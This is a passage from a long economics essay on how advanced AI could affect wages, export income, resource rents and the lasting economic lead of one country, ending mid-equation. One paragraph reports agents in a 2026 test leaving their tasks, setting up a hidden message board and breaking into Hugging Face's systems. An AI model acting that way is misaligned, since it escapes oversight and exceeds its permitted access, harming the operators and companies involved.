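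Trammell also shows that wages could fall even without a shortage of land. If robots become cheap relative to the equipment workers use, investors build so many robots that each worker, human or robot, has less equipment to work with. If equipment has an exponent of 0.4 in the production function, cutting the capital needed to build a robot by 99 percent lowers wages to about 16 percent of their previous level. Restrepo's guarantee does not cover this case because the workers in his proof need no equipment.

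Investors could also move their money out of the tools that people use, for example from a workshop with human staff to a fully automated factory. If capital becomes ten times as productive in the factory, the workshop has to earn ten times the return on its tools to keep them. With the same exponent, its workers would have about 2 percent of their old tools and 22 percent of their old wages. Their own productivity would have to rise nearly fivefold to restore their pay. In an exchange with Barnett, Trammell wrote that this effect might make him the more pessimistic of the two about wages.

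### How suddenly pay could change

Wages might rise for years before they fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages depend on the pace of automation relative to investment. It ranks tasks by how much computing they require, and machines take over the least demanding tasks first. Early automation raises wages, but later automation can lower them by crowding people into the tasks that remain. If there are always harder tasks and automation advances slowly, wages may rise forever. If human work has a maximum difficulty, wages collapse when machines reach it, and they may fall sooner if automation outpaces investment.

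*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) presents versions of this model in which machines become able to do all work in 20 years and in 5. However, the model is a poor guide to how far wages would fall. Trammell found that Korinek and Suh's figure depends on an arbitrary choice about which part of their formula to hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for human labor. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for that choice.

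According to Restrepo, the speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If methods for automating work already exist but computing is scarce, companies automate gradually, workers have time to move to other work, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but the methods don't exist yet, wages can rise or fall suddenly. For example, an interpreter might earn a large premium because no machine can yet handle a court hearing, then lose it within weeks once a machine can.

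For some time, computing may be scarce more often than not. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of visual tasks that machines could already perform, such as inspecting goods. The analysis estimated that people would remain cheaper than machines for decades in many of these tasks, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

### Physical work that is costly to automate

Under Restrepo's formula, the best-paid human skills will be those that take the most computing to replace, which probably include physical skills. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives an example in which physical work takes ten million times as much computing to replace as office work, and the supply of computing grows by about 22 percent a year. In this example, machines can take over office work after 11.5 years, and labour's share of income settles at about half. Machines can also do the physical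 work after about 92 years, and labour's share then goes to zero.

The 92-year figure is not a reliable forecast. The example has only half a million workers, which makes the date too early. It also treats one second of output from the world's AI chips as a whole year's supply, which makes the date much too late. With a workforce of 3.5 billion and a full year of computing, the same method gives about 50 years, or about 14 if computing doubled every year. Better software would bring the date forward further by reducing the computing each task takes.

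Physical work could therefore support wages for a generation or more, but probably not permanently. In the meantime, it could help a lagging country that exports the products of that work, such as garments or hand-picked fruit.

### Organising people and machines

People might also keep an advantage in working together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how well an organisation works as it grows. Two people building software can keep the whole design in their heads, but twenty spend much of their time in meetings, lose details when they hand work over and start to pursue the aims of their own sub-teams.

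In their example, each worker has a coordination score, and the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1, where *y* is the average score. The best size is six when the average is 0.75 and about 43 when it is 0.96. If the average is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing but help everyone else work together. The table gives the workers' pay as a multiple of the cost of running one copy of the AI.

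| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as capable as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than anyone at coding and writing, but no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the last row, coordinators earn more than specialists because each coordinator makes a team of very capable AIs more productive. But coordinators have still lost 80 percent of their original pay, and they earn more only because specialists have lost even more. If AI's coordination score then rises above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to support it. Some or all of the coordinators lose their jobs, while the specialists keep working in a smaller market. Imas and colleagues do not claim that this would last if AI kept improving.

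For now, AI agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who credited teamwork between agents with less than 10 percent of recent AI breakthroughs. They describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up a secret message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents had abandoned their assigned tasks. But the incident also suggests that large numbers of agents can already organise themselves around an aim of their own, so human managers may not keep their advantage in coordination for long.

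### Demand for work done by people

Some buyers may want a person to do the work even if a machine could do it better. Restrepo thinks they would often choose the better machine anyway. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Thompson and colleagues reply that no amount of computing could replace an athlete, because spectators want to see a human being struggle and win. When buyers are paying partly for the person, the cost of computing does not limit the wage.

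The ceiling is then how much buyers want to spend on human work. Tabarrok expects this to rise as other things become cheap. Google made many kinds of research almost free, and people spent the savings on restaurants and health care. Tabarrok admits that this spending could go to AI instead, for example if people lived mostly in virtual worlds and competed for status goods that only AI could make.

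Carl Shulman, who studies how an AI-run economy might work, said in a podcast interview with Wiblin that he thinks many parents would want a robot nanny, contrary to the claim that nobody ever would. A robot could be as good as the best teacher in the world, look after the child at all hours, never lose patience and give expert medical care in an emergency. Round-the-clock human care would also be very expensive, since parents who earned the same hourly wage as their nannies would have to work 168 hours to pay for one week of it. Shulman doubts that people would work that much to buy a worse service.

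His arithmetic assumes fairly equal incomes. A family living on a fortune in AI shares could easily afford five nannies. Demand for human services might therefore be strongest in a very unequal economy, where workers would depend on the tastes of the rich.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect people to earn money by checking what AI produces and accepting liability for it, as well as through status and human connection. They warn that competent checkers could become scarce, because people learn to check work by doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over junior tasks. Experts also create training data for their replacements whenever they write down what they know. Companies may be tempted to have one AI check another, but the two could miss the same errors.

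A weaver in a lagging country who sells rugs abroad has to convince buyers that a person made them. If buyers can't tell her rugs from machine-made ones, they will pay the same price for both.

### What could happen by 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic's research institute published scenarios for the American economy by Korinek and colleagues, which show how far these effects might go in a few years. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and their wage figures compare 2030 with an economy that has no AI.

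| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in office and professional jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

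In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher, because average pay is higher but fewer people are working. Income from capital is 81 percent higher. This is an early form of the separation between pay and output that Restrepo describes, and it happens while AI still does less than half of office and professional work.

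Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and found that the typical answers came closest to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about 10 percent of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

In the extreme scenario, displaced American office workers can still move into better-paid physical jobs, as long as robotics does not advance quickly. Workers abroad may not have that option. If a lagging country depends on call centres, bookkeeping or programming for American companies, its workers compete directly with AI, and most of them have no right to move to the United States, where construction wages are rising.

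## Land, minerals and ownership as income for lagging countries

A lagging country whose call centres and garment factories have lost their customers still has its land, minerals and sunlight. When AI makes labour plentiful, these resources become relatively scarce, so the country could earn more than it does today even if nobody abroad wanted its workers. But some countries have far more of these resources per person than others, and in many countries a small group would collect the income.

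### How rents rise while wages fall

In Barnett's formula for output, land has an exponent of 0.1, so landowners collect a tenth of everything the economy produces. If AI multiplies the workforce and its machines a thousandfold on the same land, output grows about 500-fold. Landowners still collect a tenth, so the rent on each hectare also grows about 500-fold. Barnett calculated that wages halve in the same case.

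In the table's starting case, the average person earns $12 a day in wages, and an equal share of the world's land would bring in $2 a day.

| Labour and capital | Daily wage | Daily rent on an equal share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|
| As before | $12 | $2 |
| 1,000 times as much | $6 | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | $3 | $500,000 |

A person with no land is much worse off, but a country needs very little land per person to be better off. Bangladesh has roughly a twentieth of the world's average land per person. In the middle row, this land would bring in $50 a day for each Bangladeshi, about four times the old average wage. Food would cost more, but people who own their fields can eat what they grow.

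These figures assume that land's share of income stays at a tenth as the economy grows. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show that who gains depends on what machines can replace. In their model, investors keep building machines until the return on them falls back to its usual level. If machines can fully replace workers, that return also determines wages, and all further gains go to natural resources, whose supply is fixed. If machines could fully replace natural resources but not workers, all the long-run gains would go to labour.

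If land's share of income fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent while output grew 500-fold, an equal share of the world's land would earn each person $10 a day, but Bangladesh's land would earn only 50 cents a day per resident.

### What could hold rents down

A technology that saves resources can make the world richer but the countries that export them poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz model a country that sells a natural resource to richer countries, which combine it with skilled labour. If skilled labour is ten times as plentiful as the resource, in the model's units, and a new technology cuts the resource's share of income from 20 to 15 percent, then by their formula world output rises by 12 percent and the exporter's income falls by 16 percent. The exporter would gain only if the resource were so scarce that the rise in output outweighed its smaller share, which in this example would require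 skilled labour to be more than 300 times as plentiful as the resource.

A century ago, Chile depended largely on exports of nitrate for fertiliser and explosives, until German chemists learned to make a replacement from nitrogen in the air. Korinek and Stiglitz worry most about oil exporters that use oil revenue to pay for imported food, and they expect exporters of rare earth metals to fare very differently. In 2021 they thought AI would probably reduce the world's demand for energy and natural resources on balance, even though data centres use a lot of power. More recent forecasts of rising electricity prices make that less certain, at least while companies are still building data centres.

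Recycling would hardly compete with mines during a boom. If copper goods last 30 years and copper use grows by 3 percent a year, scrap can supply at most about 40 percent of what manufacturers need in any year. If copper use grows by 30 percent a year, scrap can supply less than a tenth of 1 percent, because manufacturers used so little copper 30 years earlier. Once growth stops, scrap can supply nearly all the copper they need. A mining country would therefore earn most during the years of fastest construction and would have to save part of that income for later.

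Supply from space would put a ceiling on prices. If a company could deliver platinum from an asteroid for $5 million a tonne, no mine on Earth could charge more than that. A company that could put its solar collectors in orbit would pay little for desert land. Any rent also goes to the owner only as long as stronger parties respect the owner's title.

### The loss of exports made with cheap labour

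Nearly every country that has grown rich since Britain industrialised began with textiles, as The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* recounts. Making clothes takes many workers and fairly simple machines, and even a badly paid factory job is better than subsistence farming or casual work in town. Countries then moved on to more complicated products. Korea made this move faster than Japan, and China faster than Korea, because countries that started later could import machines and expertise and sell to customers who were already rich.

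Foreign customers bought from poor countries because labour there was cheap. Suppose a worker there earns $1 an hour and takes half an hour to sew a shirt, so the labour in each shirt costs 50 cents. If a machine near the customer can sew the shirt for 30 cents, and shipping from the poor country costs 10 cents, the worker has to sew it for 20 cents to compete, or 40 cents an hour. That wage falls further as the machine gets cheaper to use. A preference for human work would not help much here, since hardly anyone chooses a shirt because a person sewed it.

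Korinek and Stiglitz consider a country that sells simple goods made by its workers to richer countries that supply the capital. Suppose automation cuts labour's share of income from 60 to 50 percent. The exporter's income falls by 7 percent if the world has three units of capital per worker, but rises by 5 percent if it has ten, because output then grows enough to make up for the smaller share. Investors also respond to automation by building more capital. When capital and labour are the only inputs, this normally leaves workers better off in the end. But if production also needs natural resources, and these are scarce enough, workers can lose permanently. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that even a temporary loss could push people already living close to subsistence below it.

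Alonso, Berg and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020) that incomes in rich and poor countries could diverge even without such a change in trade. They model AI as an improvement in robots that closely substitute for workers. The model has two countries, which differ only in how much they can produce from the same inputs. The richer country has higher wages and more of the ordinary capital that makes robots useful, so it already uses more robots and gains more when they improve. For example, if the cost of renting a robot falls from $6 to $3 an hour, a factory that pays workers $25 an hour saves more by using robots, while a factory that pays $2 still saves nothing.

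Investors respond by moving their money to the richer country, and the poorer country's output falls for a while. In a version where robots replace only unskilled workers, a country with many such workers can lose permanently because its export prices fall relative to its import prices. These results come from a model, not measurements, but the model is hard to dismiss because it rests on so few assumptions. In the model, the poorer country falls behind even without a monopoly, bad government or an export ban.

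Lagging countries will probably lose income from service exports first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, thinks countries can no longer grow by exporting call-centre and back-office legal work, though he also thinks this path was always overrated and that few countries besides India and the Philippines could have followed it. The economist Dani Rodrik has proposed growth through services sold at home, such as transport and shops. Tadepalli replies that a transport industry needs goods to carry, so it cannot grow far without manufacturing.

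Garment workers may keep their jobs for longer. One reader of the Argument essay asked what evidence there was that robots would sew more cheaply than workers in poor countries, when AI so far deals mostly with text and images. This is a fair objection to the prediction that the factories will close soon, but it is weaker in the long run, for the reasons that apply to physical work in general.

Emigration would become harder at the same time. The Argument points out that the strongest case for immigration in rich countries is that their economies need more workers. If those economies stop needing workers, voters would have to support immigrants, and welfare for foreigners has never been popular. Families in poor countries would lose the money relatives abroad send home and the option of joining them.

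### Countries with ore and countries with people

The same mineral income can make one country rich and hardly affect another. A country that earns $30 billion a year in mineral rents can pay each person $10,000 a year if it has 3 million people, but only $200 if it has 150 million. The larger country may also have relied on exporting its people's work, in which case it would lose more from automation and have less mineral income per person to make up for the loss.

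Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that most developing countries will be unable to build advanced AI or humanoid robots, and will have very little international bargaining power unless they control critical resources such as rare minerals. That bargaining power would last only while buyers had no other supplier or substitute.

A populous country has a large home market. The Argument, which is otherwise pessimistic, concedes that cheap AI tools could help poor countries develop industries that sell to their own people, with less need for foreign expertise. A reader who raised this possibility with the publication imagined villages pooling their money to buy a robot, then using the proceeds to buy another. But the robots and their parts would come from abroad at first, and a country needs export income, loans or gifts to pay for them.

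Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, expects growth through labour-intensive exports to stop working and proposes a development strategy centred on robots. He argues that if robots do most of the work, their owners will get rich, so poor countries should help their companies acquire as many as they can. Tadepalli gives self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots as examples, and calls the cost of importing them the most important barrier. An ore-rich country could pay for them out of mineral rents while ore prices were high, but a populous country with few minerals would have to borrow. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, notes that many developing countries already have high public debt.

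### AI in poorer countries so far

The main development institutions disagree about how AI will affect inequality between countries. The UN Development Programme warned in 2025 that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries". *What will AI do to global inequality?* contrasts this warning with the World Bank's description of AI as a lifeline. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that poor countries can adapt cheap tools, which it calls "small AI", to local languages and needs instead of building the largest models. They can deliver these tools by text message, voice call or basic phone. The report says such tools already help with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning.

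Work in poorer countries is less exposed to AI for now than work in richer ones, according to figures from a World Bank report cited in IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026).

| Share of jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Where AI could meaningfully raise productivity | 16.2% | 18.7% |

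On these figures, poor countries would gain almost as much help from AI as rich ones and lose far fewer jobs. However, the figures cover only generative AI. Robots that could sew or harvest would put many more jobs in poor countries at risk. A national average can also hide a large loss of export income. If 2 percent of a country's workers earn a quarter of its foreign currency in call centres, automating that work would not affect most people's jobs but would make imported fuel and medicine much harder to afford.

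Whether poor countries can make use of AI is also uncertain. *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026), a working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, addresses this question. Björkegren's essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries are managers, professionals, technicians or other skilled knowledge workers, compared with 41 percent in high-income countries. Today's AI needs a good deal of human guidance, so companies in rich countries are adding it to the work of their existing staff. Poor countries have few such skilled workers. Many of their shops, farms and clinics also keep no digital records that an AI could use.

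Björkegren thinks complete automation of knowledge work might suit poor countries better than assistance for experts. A shopkeeper with little schooling could ask an AI for a whole marketing plan, while an office worker in a rich country would ask for a tidier spreadsheet. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so medical advice from an AI would fill a much larger gap in Kenya. But more intelligence doesn't always help. Björkegren doubts that millions of data scientists could do much for small farms, because other things hold those farms back.

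IMF researchers come to similar conclusions. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) argues that access to AI is not enough for countries below a certain level of education and skills, which also need people who can learn the technology, adapt it and use it. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) finds that better preparation and better access to data and technology would help low-income countries, but that rich countries would probably still gain more.

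The World Bank and the UN Development Programme could both be right, because a country can grow quickly and still fall behind. Suppose a country adopts every technology ten years after the leader. If both grow by 2 percent a year, the follower's income is 82 percent of the leader's. If both grow by 18 percent a year, which is faster than any country has grown for long, the follower's income is only 19 percent of the leader's, although the lag is still ten years. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* (Proenca 2026) compares this to cyclists riding downhill, where the same gap in seconds becomes a longer gap in metres. In the paper's central scenario, slow adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they might have been.

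Falling behind matters a great deal for buying anything that rich and poor both bid for, such as land and energy, though it may not matter to someone who buys only food, clothes and medicine.

### Whether shares secure a lasting income

A country with little ore could instead buy part of the AI industry. Many governments already have sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money in shares and bonds. Norway's fund, built from oil and gas income, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. If AI companies come to earn much of the world's income, their owners would not need wages.

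However, owners of old capital have lost their dominance before. Until the industrial revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of Europe's wealth and ran most of its governments. Industry needed enormous investments in canals, railways and factories, and aristocrats had the money to make them. Yet within a century or two, people who had started with a single workshop or mine were far richer than most of the old landowning families.

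Part of the reason is that the useful form of capital changed. A factory produced far more per hectare than a farm, so factory owners needed little land. Landowners competed with one another and did not know how much a factory could earn on a given site, so they charged ordinary prices and manufacturers kept most of the profit. Successful manufacturers could also expand out of their profits, which left outsiders few chances to buy in. The same could happen with AI. The most profitable assets might be things that nobody trades yet, and the fastest-growing companies might stay in the hands of their founders, or of the AI systems that run them.

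The usual way to avoid depending on one industry is to diversify. An aristocrat with ten thousand acres of wheat depended on farming, whereas a fund with shares in thousands of companies does not have to predict which industry will do best. But such a fund owns mostly listed companies, so it misses those that are still private and buys into new ones only after founders and early investors have taken much of the gain.

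These losses compound during rapid growth, but they need not make anyone poor. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, and a fund's holdings grow by only 80 percent each time because insiders keep the rest. The economy ends up 1,024 times as large and the fund 357 times as large. The fund's share of the world's wealth falls by about two-thirds, but its income buys far more of anything machines can make. It buys less land than before if land prices have kept pace with the economy. This may be enough for a population that wants to live comfortably and owns the land it lives on, but it is not enough for one that wants a say in later decisions.

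Land could be a better asset in this transition than it was during industrialization, when aristocrats suffered because industry made land less important. If computers and solar panels eventually fill the available space, land may become the scarce input again. A country that owned both land and shares would be protected whether or not that happened.

The price of shares is a bigger problem for poor countries. To pay each citizen $1,000 a year from a 4 percent return, a government needs $25,000 per person, or $2.5 trillion for a population of 100 million. It could start with less and reinvest the returns. At 30 percent a year, $1,000 would grow to about $51,000 in 15 years. But if sellers expect AI companies to grow that fast, they will charge more for their shares now, and the government will earn such high returns only if the companies do better than the market expects. Proenca describes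 funds that buy shares in leading AI companies as a common proposal, but argues that countries should concentrate on acquiring their own productive machines.

Shares have one advantage over taxes. Carvalho expects AI companies to avoid foreign taxes by placing their intellectual property in a tax haven and charging their local subsidiaries to use it, so that the subsidiaries report little profit. A shareholder in the parent company is still entitled to part of the profit wherever the company reports it.

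A shareholder in a foreign company depends on the courts and government of that company's home country. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Most countries need not expect the same treatment, but the case shows that even a large nuclear power may be unable to collect on assets held abroad. Equipment at home, such as a tractor, is harder to freeze, but it may still need foreign software, and Carvalho warns that leading AI companies could cut off a country in the way a union calls a strike. The companies would lose much of that power if good AI became cheap enough to run anywhere, which Carvalho thought more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A country might therefore want assets both at home and abroad, so that neither a quarrel with a foreign government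 nor a local disaster or coup threatens all of them.

### Governments that live on rents

A government that taxes wages has a practical reason to want healthy, educated and reasonably contented workers, because their taxes pay for its army and officials. This reason is weaker when most of the government's money comes from a mine, because it then mainly needs the mine, a port and enough soldiers to guard both. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse governments, more conflict or slower growth than one would expect from their wealth.

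The Argument predicts that AI will make the resource curse worse. Mining companies today need local workers, who can strike, but an automated mine would need only legal permission. The recognised government could sell that permission and keep the proceeds. Coups would become more tempting because anyone who seized the government by force would get all of that income.

The effects of the resource curse vary widely between countries. Equatorial Guinea has had large oil revenues since the 1990s, but most of its people are poor and the ruler who took power in a 1979 coup still governs. Botswana has held regular elections since independence and spent much of its diamond income on roads and schools. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because badly governed countries develop few other industries and so depend more on oil and minerals. The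 existing quality of a country's courts, elections and officials seems to matter at least as much as its resources.

That is somewhat reassuring for Norway, but Carvalho argues that AI could weaken such institutions even in rich democracies. In his account, European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because unrest threatened their safety and their factories. They supported public schools and health care partly because they needed capable workers. Once AI and robots do the work, the elite would have no material interest in other people's health or skills, and no incentive to pay for a basic income.

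Unrest might also stop being much of a threat. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped suppress further protests. China also exports the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies, where mineral income often already goes to a few people.

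Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He describes how it could happen but does not estimate its probability. He may overstate the role of material interest. In many countries, pensioners have kept their benefits long after employers stopped needing them, because they vote and because their children care about them. His argument is stronger for countries where elections already have little effect on who governs.

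His worry about taxes applies more widely. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and its own shopping. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and built its houses, the state would have few sales or wages left to tax. Governments outside the United States would also struggle to tax the American companies that had replaced local workers. A country with minerals could still charge for each tonne exported, so its government might keep its revenue longer than others, but it would then depend on the kind of income that makes it easiest for a government to ignore its citizens.

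A government can legally share such income within its own country. Korinek and Stiglitz note that a government can tax the winners from a new technology and compensate the losers, but no world government exists to do this when winners and losers live in different countries. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that redistribution can soften AI's effects on inequality in Asia, but that it lowers efficiency by an amount that depends on each country's finances and the age of its population.

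Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment account since 1982. Because everyone receives the dividend, every voter has a reason to defend it, unlike an ordinary budget surplus, and voters can remove a governor who cuts it. In a country without real elections, the same dividend would last only as long as the ruler found it useful.

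## Whether a technological lead lasts

A country that sells ore or leases out desert gets a better price if several buyers compete. After transformative AI, there might be only one large buyer if the first country to develop the technology kept pulling further ahead, or dozens if other countries copied it quickly.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson sets out the case that the country leading in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and that ratio will be the same in a century if both keep growing at the same percentage rate.

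Davidson thinks AI that can do all work would change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers. Robots and data centres would produce goods, the proceeds would pay for more of both, and the percentage growth rate would rise over time, which is called superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

His equation for a country's output after *t* years is:

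*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k Y₀ t)*

Here *Y₀* is the country's starting output, and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation implies that a country's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table follows two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with *k* set to 0.01.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
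|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2% |

The follower keeps growing along the same path as the leader and stays exactly 50 years behind, but as with Proenca's cyclists, the gap in output widens as growth speeds up. In year 50 the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so real growth would have to slow down before then. Davidson thinks growth could get very fast first, with the number of factories and robots eventually doubling within weeks.

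### Trade and self-sufficiency

The two countries in the table grow only from their own output. Davidson points out that a group of countries that trade with each other can grow as fast as a single large economy. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and three smaller countries start with 1 each. If the three form a trading bloc without the leader, their combined output grows from 3 to 30 in 30 years, while the leader's grows from 2 to 5.

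A country or bloc needs more than half of the world's output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. China might pass 50 percent instead if it led in AI, particularly if the most advanced systems required a huge industrial expansion.

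However, a bare majority of world output would be a much smaller advantage than a 70 percent share. By Davidson's equation, a country with 70 percent would have to grow about sevenfold before it produced ten times as much as everyone else combined. With 51 percent, it would have to grow about 220-fold, which would give the others far more time to react.

No country makes everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so if the United States cut off all trade, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that the loss of output from ending trade might be temporary. If output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, a country with 60 percent of the world's output would keep that share, and if output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw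 from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

This reply depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. If American output fell to a third of its current level while the rest of the world, which would still have ASML, kept two-thirds of its own, the American share of world output would drop from 60 percent to 43 percent, making the United States the smaller bloc.

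### How quickly others could copy the leader

Davidson finds the objection from diffusion the most convincing, which is that the leader has to discover new technology while everyone else can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The same has happened with AI. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when given more computing power to work through a problem, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

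A government could try to stop this by banning its companies from selling their best products abroad. The ban would lower the country's output but raise its eventual share of world output. Davidson doubts that the United States would impose one in ordinary circumstances, because its companies would lose enormous sales and many Americans would dislike impoverishing other democracies. He thinks a ban is more likely if a small group has seized power with the help of obedient AI, or if the United States and its allies want to outgrow authoritarian countries.

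He also argues that most of the new industry would probably be outside the United States, even if the country leads in AI. AI can design a robot, but people and machines have to build it, and most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. An American AI system might therefore teach German workers to make robots with the machinery they already have. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany, where they would build the next generation and German engineers could study them.

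Countries with factories and skilled workers would gain most from this. A poor country whose main industry is sewing shirts would have less to offer an AI building robots, and its workers would have to wait for the technology to reach them from Germany or China.

### Why a lead of a few months might be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks copying would be too slow for rivals to catch up. Companies today may need a year or more to take apart and copy a rival's product. If AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress, and a copy would be obsolete before it went on sale. Leaks would also become rarer, because no human employee would know the important secrets.

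Davidson answered that the copiers would also have AI and could learn from the finished product. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind the frontier would be much slower at copying. Davidson conceded that during very rapid software progress, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, so copying might fail for a while. But he expects software progress to slow eventually. Everyone would then soon have AI of similar quality, and if building industry still took years, the others could catch up.

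Their disagreement is therefore largely about how fast industry could grow during the lead. Suppose the leader starts with 5 percent of the world's industrial capacity and has six months before anyone else gets comparable AI, while capacity elsewhere doesn't grow. The leader would end up with about 7 percent of the world's capacity if its own doubled every year, and 77 percent if it doubled every month.

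The same arithmetic applies to a single company. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. If its machinery doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the world's entire stock of productive physical capital, which is about $400 trillion. If it doubled every year, the company would have less than $2 trillion. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling unlikely, because he expected capital to take about a year to double just after AI could do all work. He later decided that the nine months should start only after rapid software progress had ended, when robots might be much better. He now considers the scenario more plausible, though still unlikely.

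Suppliers could slow down the leading AI company. ASML, for example, could refuse to sell it machines cheaply, knowing that a second customer would have comparable AI in six months. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could get around this by buying directly from ASML's suppliers or hiring ASML's staff. Davidson expects that to take many months, which is as long as the lead. The leader could also prolong its lead by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects. Davidson regards sabotage as the best argument that a single company could succeed.

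### Whether a winning bloc would hold together

Davidson also considers the objection that people might prefer that no group outgrow another, if they foresaw that a bloc that outgrew the rest could itself split. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy and 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

Davidson gives several reasons why they might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that made a later split unlikely, or use AI to make promises they could not break. If a single country outgrew the rest of the world, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government the most persuasive.

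Government might be a weaker safeguard than he suggests. It works only while the state is stronger than the machines' owners, and Carvalho's worry about lost tax revenue applies here too. Allies have even less protection, because no government has authority over an alliance. The United States produces much of the output of any American-led bloc, so smaller members could reasonably fear being left out next. They might be safest if they kept trading with countries outside the bloc, which would help the technology spread.

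Davidson concludes that a leading country or bloc probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. Even then, he expects the followers to catch up once the leader runs out of things to discover, unless the leader has used its lead to take most of the resources in space.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation has no term for copying, but Sytsma (2026) includes copying in the model in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap between a leader and a follower, so that the follower can't restore the balance by its own efforts. A head start of any size doesn't qualify on its own, because the gap might close again.

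The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in technology (*T*), in how widely they use AI (*D*, for deployment) and in the hardware to run it (*H*). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. In simplified notation, and once the head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

*change in T = aT + bD*

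*change in D = cT + dD*

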